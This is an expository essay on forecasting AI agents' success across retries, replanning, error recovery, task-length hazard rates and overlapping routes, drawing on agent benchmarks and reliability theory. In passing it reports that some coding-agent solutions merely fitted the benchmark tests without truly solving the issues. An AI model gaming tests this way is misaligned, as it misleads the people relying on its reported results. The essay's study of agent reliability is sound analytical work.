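A better test gives a model the same problem with and without a failed attempt in view. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of 11 models on reasoning problems. Most of the openly available models lost 10 to 20 percentage points in mathematics, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on one set of competition problems. Stronger models lost less. With a single failed draft, GPT-5 lost at most about six points on any of four such sets, and Gemini 3 Pro at most about four. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle that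 asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, answers written with a failed draft in view were also more similar to it in structure than fresh answers were. This is good evidence that a failed attempt can do harm. However, the drafts came from a fixed group of models, so a model was often reading another model's mistake, and it had no tools to test its new answer.

For agents that do have tools, the evidence so far suggests the opposite. When Ye and colleagues showed their repair agent the transcript of its failed attempt, it succeeded on 39.2% of retries, compared with 29.8% without the transcript. The difference is not statistically significant, but the margin of error rules out all but a small harm. With the transcript, the agent gave up without changing any file in 14% of retries, compared with 31% without it. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because 11 of the 71 successful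 repairs made with the transcript broke some other test, compared with 3 of the 54 made without it.

An agent can also waste a retry by repeating its plan. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) includes 24 summaries that agents wrote on restarting a puzzle they had failed. In all 24, the agent blamed the way it had carried out the plan or observed its results. In 15, the agent intended to continue or retest the same plan, and no summary contained a different one. Similarly, when Applis and colleagues gave USEagent an earlier, incomplete repair that was in the wrong place, the agent often kept modifying it when it should have discarded it.

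Starting over removes such false leads, but it also discards useful work. Srinivasan and colleagues used their recorded runs to simulate stopping an agent early and restarting it within the same total budget. In 216 of 224 combinations of settings, letting the agent finish solved more issues at a lower average cost, partly because they could not tell from the early stages of a run which attempts at a given issue would fail.

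### When the simple formula is about right

The retry formula works when the cause of one failure is gone by the time of the next attempt. If heavy traffic made the courier miss Wednesday's ferry, Thursday's is a nearly fresh chance. A crew strike would probably stop Thursday's ferry too, though it might be over by next month. A forecaster can ask why the first attempt would fail and how long that cause would last, because the number of attempts matters less than how many times the conditions change between them.

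Retries are also close to independent when the agent can change its target. For example, a charity collector needs one donation from anyone in a large town, where half the residents never give and the others give 60% of the time. Five calls at the same door have a 49% chance of success, as they did for the courier. Five calls at five unrelated doors have an 83% chance, which matches the formula. Meir and colleagues prove the corresponding result for language models: if the model moves to a fresh problem after each failure, the formula works with the average success rate. They recommend this approach to anyone who wants to solve as many problems as possible on a fixed budget. It doesn't help someone who needs the answer to one particular problem.

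Trying the step again by a different means, such as another agent, can help for the same reason. In the security experiment of Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 198 programs in at least one of its four attempts. Together with the next two agents, it repaired 226. This comparison overstates the benefit of combining agents, because the three had twelve attempts in total instead of four, but the agents clearly did not all fail on the same programs. All eleven agents in the study failed on another 20 programs.

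The formula's estimate is sometimes too low. Suppose a thief knows that a lock has ten possible codes, so the first attempt has a one in ten chance. Five random attempts, with repeats allowed, have a 41% chance of opening the lock, but trying five different codes has a 50% chance, because each failure rules one out and raises the chance of the next from 1/10 to 1/9, then 1/8 and so on. Jensen's inequality does not apply here, since the attempts are dependent even for a known lock. The thief has this advantage only if they remember which codes have failed, the number of possible codes is limited, and the owner doesn't notice and change the code.

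### One success or every success

The retry formula gives the chance of at least one success, but some goals require success every time. A spread of difficulty has the opposite effect on these goals, making a long run of successes more likely than independence would suggest, because the agent succeeds at the easy tasks again and again. If attempts were independent, Devstral-2 would have solved 10% of the SWE-bench Verified issues in all five attempts, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that it solved 49.1%.

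The two measures can differ widely. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. The model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of single attempts. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% all 20 times. The 89% figure is the relevant one when a single success is enough, as it can be for a burglar, but a customer who relies on the agent repeatedly would care more about the 11%.

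Succeeding at least once helps only if the agent can recognise the success. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that in computer security, an attack that works is proof of success, but a repair that blocks one known attack may leave others open. Brown and colleagues tested a model on mathematics problems without an automatic check. When they raised the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems the model got right at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the model still had to choose one answer, and the usual methods of choosing, such as taking the most common answer, picked the right one for only 41.4% of problems, up from 40.5%.

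When few attempts are correct, most of the answers that pass an imperfect test may be wrong. Suppose a test accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 60% of attempts are correct, the first answer to pass is correct 97% of the time. If only 1% are correct, it is correct just 17% of the time. Allowing more attempts raises the chance that an answer will pass, but not the chance that the first one to pass is correct. This matters for coding agents, which usually rely on tests to decide when to stop. Applis and colleagues examined 218 solutions from USEagent that had met the benchmark's criteria and judged that 23 of them merely fitted the tests.

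Finally, failure does less damage in most of these experiments than in ordinary life. Li and colleagues restored the business records to their original state before every attempt. Outside a benchmark, an agent that refunds the wrong customer has to start its next attempt with the money already gone.

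## Replanning after a failure

An agent that has refunded the wrong customer can't go back to the start, but it can choose its next action to suit its new situation. Its chance of success then depends on the time and money it has left, the routes still open, and any damage it can't undo.

Suppose a storm has stopped the ferry, and the courier can cross the estuary either in a hired boat or by a road that often floods. The boat has a 50% chance of getting across. If it fails, there is a 20% chance that it capsizes and the parcel sinks; otherwise, the courier returns to shore. The road gives a 40% chance of crossing, and if it is flooded, the courier turns back. The courier can try each route only once, and the two outcomes are independent.

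A courier who considers only the boat has a 50% chance of crossing. The boat fails harmlessly 40% of the time, and the road has a 40% chance of success, so trying the boat first and then the road gives 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 66%. Trying the road first gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. The courier should therefore start with the road, even though it is less likely to succeed, because failing there always leaves the boat available.

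A sunken parcel is a *dead end*, a situation from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. The boat is just as likely to capsize if the agent tries it second, but by then the agent has no other route left to lose. Starting with the road therefore gives the same 70% chance of success as the formula for parallel steps, while starting with the boat gives a chance four percentage points lower.

### The best chance from each situation

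Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that choose actions to reach a goal, do this calculation for every situation the agent might meet. Write V(s) for the best achievable chance of success from situation s. It equals 1 at the goal and 0 at a dead end. Everywhere else:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a, taken in situation s, leads to situation s′. For each available action, the agent multiplies the value of every possible next situation by its probability and adds the results. It then takes the action with the highest sum. The courier works backwards from the end. V is 0.5 when only the boat is left and 0.4 when only the road is left. At the start, the chance of success is 66% if the courier tries the boat first and 70% if the courier tries the road first, so the courier takes the road.

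The same reasoning applies to any two independent routes when the agent can try each once. The agent should start with the route that has the lower ratio of dead-end probability to success probability. This ratio is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, for the boat and zero for the road, so it should try the road first.

The equation also shows that r, the chance of delivery after something on the original list has gone wrong, is the average value of the situations that a first failure might leave. For a courier who starts with the boat, r is 32%, because the road is still useful after four in five boat failures. For one who starts with the road, r is 50%.

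The equation works only if the description of a situation includes everything that affects the agent's later chances. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, include the remaining budget, so a courier at the roadside with £50 is in a different situation from one there with £5. One of their test problems is a simulated attack on a computer network, in which the attacker can try each exploit only once because repeating it on an unchanged network would give the same result. The description therefore lists the untried exploits. If a failed boat trip suggests that the storm is worse than expected, the description has to include that too, and the 40% estimate for the road will be too high.

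An agent may always have another action to try and still have no chance of success. Suppose the courier can drive back and forth forever between two villages, neither of which has a way across the water. The equation requires only that the two villages have equal values, so a value of 1 for both would satisfy it even though the parcel never arrives. Steinmetz and colleagues explain that one way to avoid this error is to start with low estimates and work upwards, which always leads to the true values.

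When an agent can retry freely, its chance of completing a long plan can depend mainly on how often it hits a dead end, even if dead ends are rare. Suppose each attempt at a stage succeeds 60% of the time, hits a dead end 5% of the time, and otherwise leaves the agent free to try again. If the attempts are independent and the agent never runs out of time, it passes the stage with a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.05), or 92%, and passes ten such stages in a row with a probability of 45%. With only one attempt at each stage, it would pass all ten with a probability of 0.6%, so retrying raises the chance more than seventyfold. If 10% of attempts hit a dead end and 60% still succeed, the chance of passing all ten stages with retries falls from 45% to 21%.

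### A planner that ignored the odds

Finding V exactly can take too long when a problem has very many possible situations. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that avoids the calculation by ignoring the probabilities. It converts the problem into one in which each action has only one possible outcome, then runs FF, an existing planner for such problems. FF returns a single list of steps, which the program follows until something unexpected happens. It then runs FF again from its current situation to get a new list.

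The program has two versions. The earlier one assumes that every action will have its most likely outcome. The later one treats each possible outcome as a separate action that the agent could choose, as if a courier could decide that the road will be dry.

The first version won the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, even though most of its rivals used the probabilities. Yoon and colleagues did not enter the 2006 competition, but they ran the later version on its problems and compared it with the official winner, a program named FPG. There were nine kinds of problem, with 15 problems of each kind and 30 trials per problem. FF-Replan had the higher success rate on eight of the nine kinds. Averaging the rates separately for problems with and without dead ends gives:

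| Kinds of problem in 2006 | FF-Replan | FPG |
|---|---|---|
| Four without dead ends | 95% | 58% |
| Five with dead ends | 62% | 50% |

The two groups of problems differ in other ways, so dead ends may not explain all of the drop from 95% to 62%. The 2004 competition offers a closer comparison. In one of its problems, the agent drives to a destination and may get a flat tyre on the way. One road has spare tyres along it and the other has none, and a flat tyre without a spare is a dead end. Each version of FF-Replan arrived in only 7 of 30 trials, while one rival arrived in all 30. A second problem was similar except that the agent could call for a spare, at a cost. In that problem, both versions arrived every time.

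FF-Replan also did badly at stacking blocks that might explode and destroy the table. The sensible strategy is to set off a block's explosion somewhere harmless before building the tower, but that step serves no purpose in a plan that assumes the best outcome. The later version succeeded in 5 of 30 trials in 2004. Every rival scored zero, so using the probabilities did not guarantee success either. By 2006 the exploding-block problems had become easier, and FF-Replan did better on them than any official entrant.

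Yoon and colleagues concluded that the program did so well because most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. The results are more encouraging for estimating r, because they show that an agent can gain a great deal from replanning without foresight, or even a rough idea of the odds, when its failures are harmless. It may need more time, though. On the 2006 version of an ordinary block-stacking problem, FF-Replan took an average of 73 actions per success, while a rival that solved every trial took 37. With a tight budget, the extra actions could themselves lead to a dead end.

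### When planning ahead does better

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems put a replanner at a disadvantage. The essay *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* restates their conditions informally. The problem must have more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which path it takes. It must also have a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing a different action at some point, though every action available there leaves some chance of success. Without such a dead end, a poor choice may waste time but does not put the goal out of reach.

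The simplest example is a climber stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls, someone nearby will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it has a 40% chance of a fatal fall, after which replanning can't help. V is 1 because calling for help always works. However, a planner that assumes the most likely outcome treats climbing down as safe, since it succeeds 60% of the time, and chooses it over the longer plan of calling and waiting. A planner that treats every outcome as a free choice makes the same mistake if it looks for the shortest plan.

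A partial remedy is for the planner to score each outcome by minus the logarithm of its probability and choose the plan with the lowest total. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so this finds the single list of outcomes with the highest product. For the climber, the planner correctly chooses to call for help. For the courier, it chooses the boat, because 50% is more than 40%, and switches to the road only if the boat fails, which gives a 66% chance of success. Multiplying out each list of steps and picking the best one can therefore lead an agent to act in the wrong order, and a forecaster to underestimate the agent's chances.

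How much an agent loses by replanning without foresight depends on the dead end. The boat gives the courier a 50% chance of success, replanning without foresight raises it to 66%, and the best policy raises it to 70%. The climber could be certain of success, but has only a 60% chance when replanning without foresight. To credit an agent with recovering from failure, a forecaster therefore needs to know which failures are final and whether the agent would recognise the danger before acting.

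### How often AI agents recover

An AI agent chooses most of its actions after seeing the result of the previous one, so it can replan at every step. How well it replans has to be tested experimentally. This section covers cases where the agent has to correct its own mistake within a single run, unlike the separate attempts in the previous section, which usually began from a clean start.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,259 recorded runs of agents browsing the web, editing documents and moving information between applications. Two language models marked the errors in each run, and three researchers checked every label. In one run, an agent looking up flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the problem at the next step and later reopened the airline's site. The agents fixed 725 of 1,403 such errors,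 or 52%, without outside help.

Recovery took a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 46% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 66%. The gap was about the same on tasks where these two models and a third had all made errors. All the models in the study are well behind the best current ones, so today's agents may recover more often.

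Among the 727 runs that contained an error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they fixed every error, 20.6% of those where they fixed none, and 18.0% of those where they fixed only some. Agents that fixed only some errors did no better than those that fixed none, as one would expect if every step of a task is necessary, because a single unresolved error is then enough to make the task fail. The difference between fixing every error and fixing none is probably larger than the effect of recovery, because a hard task makes errors harder to fix and also makes the agent more likely to fail for other reasons.

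The same caution applies to learning within a run. After fixing one error, agents fixed 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. The gap could also arise without learning if some types of error are both common and easy to fix, because those types would tend to appear in the same-type pairs.

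### Which ways of recovering work

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) studied what agents do after an error. They gave nine language models 224 office tasks in simulated copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, such as creating a shared calendar and finding a time when a colleague was free. Another language model then classified the errors and the agents' responses in 4,032 runs.

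Looking up the correct value was associated with higher scores for eight of the nine models, and breaking the task into smaller steps was associated with higher scores for six. Repeating the same action predicted failure for eight models, and turning to a fallback predicted failure for seven. Agents may turn to a fallback only when everything else has failed, so the fallback result is not necessarily evidence against switching routes. Agents also used fallbacks in only 7% of runs, compared with 80% for looking up a value.

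Pysklo and colleagues provide better evidence by running the tasks with and without the relevant software documentation. With it, the recovery rate rose by 21 percentage points both for errors in the details of a request and for errors of reasoning. The documentation also prevented many errors, so the remaining ones may have been of a different kind. Agents still never recovered after choosing the wrong software function or leaving part of the task undone. In the second case, the agent may get no error message.

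Repeating the same action is sometimes the right response to a failure. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, distinguish four kinds of failed request. The agent should try again if a service is temporarily unavailable, correct the request if it contains a mistake, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. The right response to the fourth kind, ambiguous failures such as a missing file, depends on the context. In their tests, five of six small and medium-sized open models repeated the request after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did.

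Woo and colleagues then added a note after each unambiguous failure, describing what had happened and advising the agent whether to retry, correct the request or stop. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks in which tools break down, the notes raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The models and tools stayed the same, so the agents had often missed an available way to recover. The notes made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, whose 24 longer tasks included data that became corrupted without any error message.

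A forecaster who lists the options open to an agent after a failure is estimating V, the best chance of success those options allow. A real agent may do much worse. The gap should narrow as agents improve, because better decisions raise an agent's chance of success, up to V, even if the options stay the same.

### Failure rates on longer tasks

If agents fix only about half of their errors, long tasks should be much harder for them than short ones. A debate about how quickly success declines as tasks get longer has also become a debate about how well agents recover from errors. It began with data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and summarises each agent by its *50% time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's original study in early 2025, had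 a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of how success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, given that it has not failed already. This chance is the *hazard rate*, and if it is constant, success declines like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

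S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and T is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon should be about 32% as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates put the ratio at 25%, which is within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

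The first inference is reasonable, but we can infer little about recovery from a constant hazard. Suppose an agent makes errors at random, averaging one per hour of human work, and any error it doesn't fix makes the task fail. If it fixes none, its half-life is 42 minutes. If it fixes 55%, roughly the rate that Duan and colleagues found on desktop tasks, the half-life is 92 minutes. If it fixes 90%, the half-life is almost seven hours. The hazard is constant in all three cases, so recovery lengthens the half-life without changing the shape of the curve.

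Ord had also noticed that people's success rate seemed to fall more slowly than a constant hazard would imply. People succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded at 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but the actual figure was above 20%. Possible reasons were that people are better at correcting mistakes, or that the data combined people of different abilities.

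Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible formula, the *Weibull distribution*:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The parameter λ sets the timescale, and κ sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. Hamilton took the results as a sign that success comes from overcoming problems along the way, and that humans correct their errors better than AI agents do.

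Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted in February 2026 that the constant-hazard hypothesis was probably wrong. What convinced him was that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The change makes a large difference to estimates far from the 50% horizon. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical agents that all have a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task:

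| Length of task | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | κ = 0.6, typical of AI agents | κ = 0.37, as for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

For the eight-hour task, multiplying eight one-hour chances of success gives 0.4%, and the typical κ gives more than twenty times as much. The exact figures in the top and bottom rows deserve little weight, though. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and METR's own curve for the other seven. The two curves nearly coincide for tasks of medium difficulty, but Ord notes that the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time differs by a factor of twenty between them.

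### Recovery or a mixture of tasks

Hamilton's interpretation assumes that the hazard declines as an agent works through a task. METR's data do not show this directly, because they record whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong. The hazard at the fifth hour is estimated by comparing success rates on five-hour tasks with those on shorter ones.

The courier's quiet and busy weeks show how misleading this comparison can be. Each success made the next one more likely only because it was a sign of a quiet week. The same can happen with an agent's tasks. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and 30% for each hour of a hard one, and that half the tasks of every length are easy. It will complete 60% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks, 38% of three-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its apparent hazard falls from 40% in the first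 hour to 12% in the fourth because almost all of its successes on longer tasks are on easy ones. The hazard within each task is constant, and the agent may never have recovered from an error.

Ord had described this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, warning that a suite of tasks that differ in difficulty per minute would appear to have a declining hazard even if the hazard was constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) raises this as an objection to both Hamilton's reading and Ord's revision. It argues that time-horizon curves cannot separate a change in the hazard within tasks from differences between tasks, a problem long familiar to demographers. Repeated runs of the same tasks can separate the two effects.

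Running each task twice can help show whether the hazard declines because tasks differ in difficulty or because it falls within each task. In the example, the agent completes 33% of four-hour tasks, and a single run of each task would give that figure in either case. If the whole decline came from differences between tasks, the agent would have a 66% chance on the easy ones and a 1% chance on the hard ones, and it would complete 22% of the tasks in both runs. If all four-hour tasks were equally difficult and the hazard fell within each one, the agent would have a 33% chance on every task and would complete only 11% of them in both runs. Recording when each run goes wrong would be a more direct test.

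Repeated runs of coding agents suggest that the differences are large. The runs that Srinivasan and colleagues analysed had an intraclass correlation above 0.7, compared with 0.47 for the four-hour tasks in this example. The comparison is rough because their software issues varied in length as well as in difficulty per hour. Even so, differences of that size could account for much of the apparent decline in the hazard, though there may also be a real decline.

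Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs. It hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Difficulty therefore increases much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in time. The early rise is probably small because the half-hour tasks in the collection happen to suit AI models. Reading the curve as a hazard rate would instead imply that an agent that gets through the first two minutes is very unlikely to fail before the thirtieth.

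The shape of the curve doesn't show how well agents recover, since an agent can have a constant hazard while fixing nine errors in ten, or a falling hazard while fixing none. The gap between AI agents and humans isn't better evidence, because the human data combine people of different abilities, which would lower κ on its own. Labelled runs, such as those of Duan and colleagues, are better evidence because they show the errors and how the agent responded to them.

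A forecaster can still use the success rates observed in the curves to estimate an agent's chance on a typical eight-hour task from the same collection, without knowing why the hazard appears to fall. The reason does matter when forecasting a particular plan. If the hazard falls because the collection contains many easy tasks, a plan known to be hard will not benefit from the fall, and its chance of success may be close to what a constant, high hazard would give.

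An observed success rate already includes any recovery the agent managed during the run. Raising a benchmark rate of 60% because the agent can fix its own mistakes counts that ability twice. Only options that the test did not offer, such as starting again or asking someone else, justify an increase. The test conditions may also be a reason to lower the rate. METR's original tasks involved no other agents and placed few limits on resources, as Ord points out, so an agent could make expensive mistakes without running out of money or provoking anyone.

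## Routes that overlap and are counted twice

A forecaster can also count alternative routes twice. Suppose an engineer lists ten ways to get a factory running by spring and gives each a 20% chance. All ten need the same permit, which the authorities grant 25% of the time. With the permit, each way has an 80% chance of working, independently of the others, so its overall chance is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%.

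All ten ways need the permit, and the chance of getting it is 25%. With the permit, each way has an 80% chance of working, so at least one almost certainly will. The chance of success is therefore 0.25 × (1 − 0.2^10), or just under 25%. Adding the ten separate 20% chances gives 200%, which can't be a probability. Multiplying the ten chances of failure and subtracting the result from one gives 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, which looks sensible but is also wrong because it treats the ten ways as independent.

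The engineer who gets 200% or 89% is *double counting*, adding the same chance of success more than once because the routes overlap. A second way of starting the factory raises the true chance from 20% to 24%, and the other eight together raise it only to 25%.

### Three calculations

Adding is exact only if the routes exclude one another, so that no two can both succeed. Multiplying the chances of failure is exact if the routes are independent. A third method, *inclusion–exclusion*, is always exact. For two routes A and B:

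P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The sum P(A) + P(B) double-counts the cases in which both routes succeed, so the last term subtracts them once. For the first two ways of starting the factory, the chance that both succeed is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 16%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 20% + 20% − 16%, or 24%. With three routes, the formula adds the three individual chances, subtracts the chance of each pair succeeding together, and adds back the chance of all three succeeding. The signs keep alternating in the same way for more routes.

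The method requires the chance of every combination of routes, and ten routes have 1,023 combinations. Stopping early gives only a bound. The sum of the single-route chances is an upper bound, and subtracting the chances of all the pairs from it gives a lower bound. These bounds can be too loose to be useful, as for the factory, where they are 200% and minus 520%.

A forecaster can add the probabilities of different routes without double counting by defining the routes so that they can't overlap. For example, "the parcel first arrives by ferry" and "the parcel first arrives by road" can't both be true, except in a tie, even if the sender has posted two parcels. The earlier formula for adding routes in order avoids double counting for the same reason.

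Adding the chances of independent routes is a good approximation when those chances are small. Two independent routes with a 1% chance each have a 1.99% chance that at least one succeeds, which is close to the sum of 2%. But if the routes share an unlikely step, adding can greatly overstate the chance of success, even when each route's chance is small. If the authorities granted the permit only 0.25% of the time, each of the ten ways would have a 0.2% chance. The sum would be 2% and the independent calculation would give 1.98%, but the true chance could not exceed 0.25%, because all ten ways need the permit.

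### Overlap without a bottleneck

Routes can overlap even if no single step belongs to all of them. Suppose one road leads from a warehouse to a northern port and another to a southern port. A ferry runs from each port to the town across the water, and a coast road joins the two ports. Each of the five links has an independent 50% chance of being open, and the courier has time to try every route. Reliability engineers call this arrangement a *bridge*, with the coast road as the middle link.

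The courier has four routes. Two go straight through one port, and each has a 25% chance of being open. The other two use the coast road to change ports, and each has a 12.5% chance. The four chances add up to 75%. Treating the four routes as independent gives 1 − 0.75² × 0.875², or 57%.

Huseby and Dahl find the exact answer by considering the middle link, the coast road, first. If it is open, the courier needs at least one open road and at least one open ferry, which has a chance of 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25%. If it is closed, the courier needs one of the two direct routes, which has a chance of 1 − 0.75², or 43.75%. The average of the two is exactly 50%. Inclusion–exclusion gives the same result. In thirty-seconds, it adds 24 for the single routes, subtracts 11 for the pairs, adds 4 for the triples and subtracts 1 for all four, which leaves 16.

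The round number comes from a symmetry between the routes and the minimal cut sets, which are the sets of closures just large enough to cut off the town. These are both roads, both ferries, and two sets of three that include the coast road. They have the same sizes as the routes and overlap in the same pattern. When each link has a 50% chance of being open, the courier is therefore as likely to find the town cut off as to get through.

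All five links are independent here. The four routes are dependent only because they share links, so a forecaster can't treat routes as independent just because the steps of a plan are.

### How positive dependence affects chains and alternatives

Assuming independence when steps tend to succeed together has opposite effects on a chain and on a set of alternatives. The theorem needs a precise form of positive dependence, which Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, introduced under the name *association*. Write 1 for a step that succeeds and 0 for one that fails, and consider any score that an extra success can never lower, such as the number of successes. The steps are associated if no two such scores have a negative *covariance*, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For associated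 steps:

P(all succeed) ≥ the product of the chances of success

P(at least one succeeds) ≤ 1 − the product of the chances of failure

The proof of the first line splits off one step at a time. "The first step succeeds" and "all the other steps succeed" are both scores of the permitted kind, so their covariance is at least zero. The chance that all the steps succeed is therefore at least the chance that the first succeeds times the chance that all the others do. Repeating the argument on the remaining steps gives the product of the individual chances. For the second line, failures are associated whenever successes are, so the same argument shows that the chance of every step failing is at least the product of the chances of failure. Subtracting both sides from one reverses the inequality, so the chance that at least one step succeeds is at most one minus that product.

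Checking that every pair of steps is independent isn't enough to justify multiplying all their chances of success. Suppose two steps each succeed if a separate fair coin lands heads, and a third succeeds if and only if exactly one of the first two does. Any two of these steps are independent, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%, but all three can never succeed together.

Association often follows from the way a plan works. Independent steps are associated, and so are any scores computed from them that can only rise when more steps succeed. If each step becomes more likely to succeed as the agent's skill increases, and the steps are otherwise independent, they are associated. Routes built from associated steps are associated too. This is why treating the bridge's routes as independent gave 57%, which is too high, and why the same calculation can never give too low a figure for routes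 that only share some independent steps.

Most plans are chains in which some links have alternatives, so the two errors pull against each other. Huseby and Dahl conclude that for such a system nobody can say in general which way a false assumption of independence will push the answer. The courier's four-stage plan illustrates this, with a 90% chance per attempt in a quiet week and 30% in a busy one:

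| Options at each stage | Chance assuming independence | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 13% | 33% |
| Two | 50% | 51% |
| Three | 77% | 59% |

Assuming independence makes the estimate far too low when there is one option at each stage. With two options the errors almost cancel, and with three the estimate is much too high, because extra options help much less in a busy week than they would at the average of 60%. A forecaster who starts from a fixed list of steps and then adds alternatives can therefore go from underestimating the agent to overestimating it while still assuming independence.

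### Bounds from routes and cut sets

The theorem also gives limits for networks that are too large to calculate exactly. The upper limit treats the routes as independent alternatives. The lower limit treats the minimal cut sets as an independent chain in which each set must have at least one working member:

∏ over cut sets of P(at least one member works) ≤ P(goal) ≤ 1 − ∏ over routes of P(the route fails)

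These are the *Esary–Proschan bounds*. For the bridge, they are 43% and 57%, and the true value is 50%. The limits that hold under any dependence are wider: 25% from the best single route and 75% from the weakest single cut set.

Both bounds still hold if the steps are associated but not independent, provided that the forecaster uses the true chance for each whole route and each whole cut set. Multiplying the chances of individual steps to get those figures would assume independence again. Esary and colleagues used association to extend the lower bound to systems whose parts fail and are then repaired.

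Which bound is closer depends on how likely the steps are to succeed and whether the routes share them. If each link of the bridge has a 90% chance of being open, the lower bound is 97.81% and the true figure is 97.85%. If each has a 10% chance, the upper bound is 2.19% and the true figure is 2.15%. But the upper bound can be far off when all the routes share one unlikely step, as the factory's do. The factory has only two cut sets, the permit alone and the ten remaining parts together. These share no member, so the lower bound is exact.

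### Routes that succeed at different times

Dependence can also be negative. Suppose the wind always closes exactly one of two harbours, and each is open half the time. A courier who can use either harbour always gets through, and one who needs both never does. Assuming independence would give chances of 75% and 25%, so it underestimates the first and overestimates the second, the reverse of its errors under positive dependence. Adding the two harbours' chances gives the correct 100% for the first courier, because the harbours are never open together.

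A forecaster who doesn't know how the routes depend on each other can say only that the chance of at least one working is no lower than the best route's chance and no higher than the sum of all the routes' chances. For ten routes with a 20% chance each, the range is 20% to 100%. An agent might pick a second route that works in conditions that stop the first, such as a road that stays clear when storms stop the ferry. But the more routes there are, the less negatively correlated they can be on average. For ten equally likely routes, the average correlation can't be below −0.11, and it can be as high as 1. A forecaster should therefore have a specific reason, such as the storms above, before assuming that a long list of routes gives a better chance of success than independent routes would.

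### Programs written separately

Engineers have tested whether alternatives that look separate fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, the computer runs all the versions, and a vote decides the output. The method is most valuable if the versions fail independently, because two or three would then rarely be wrong together.

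In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

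Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them correct. In a preliminary analysis, they also found that every shared fault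 involved programs from both universities, so having different teachers did not prevent these faults.

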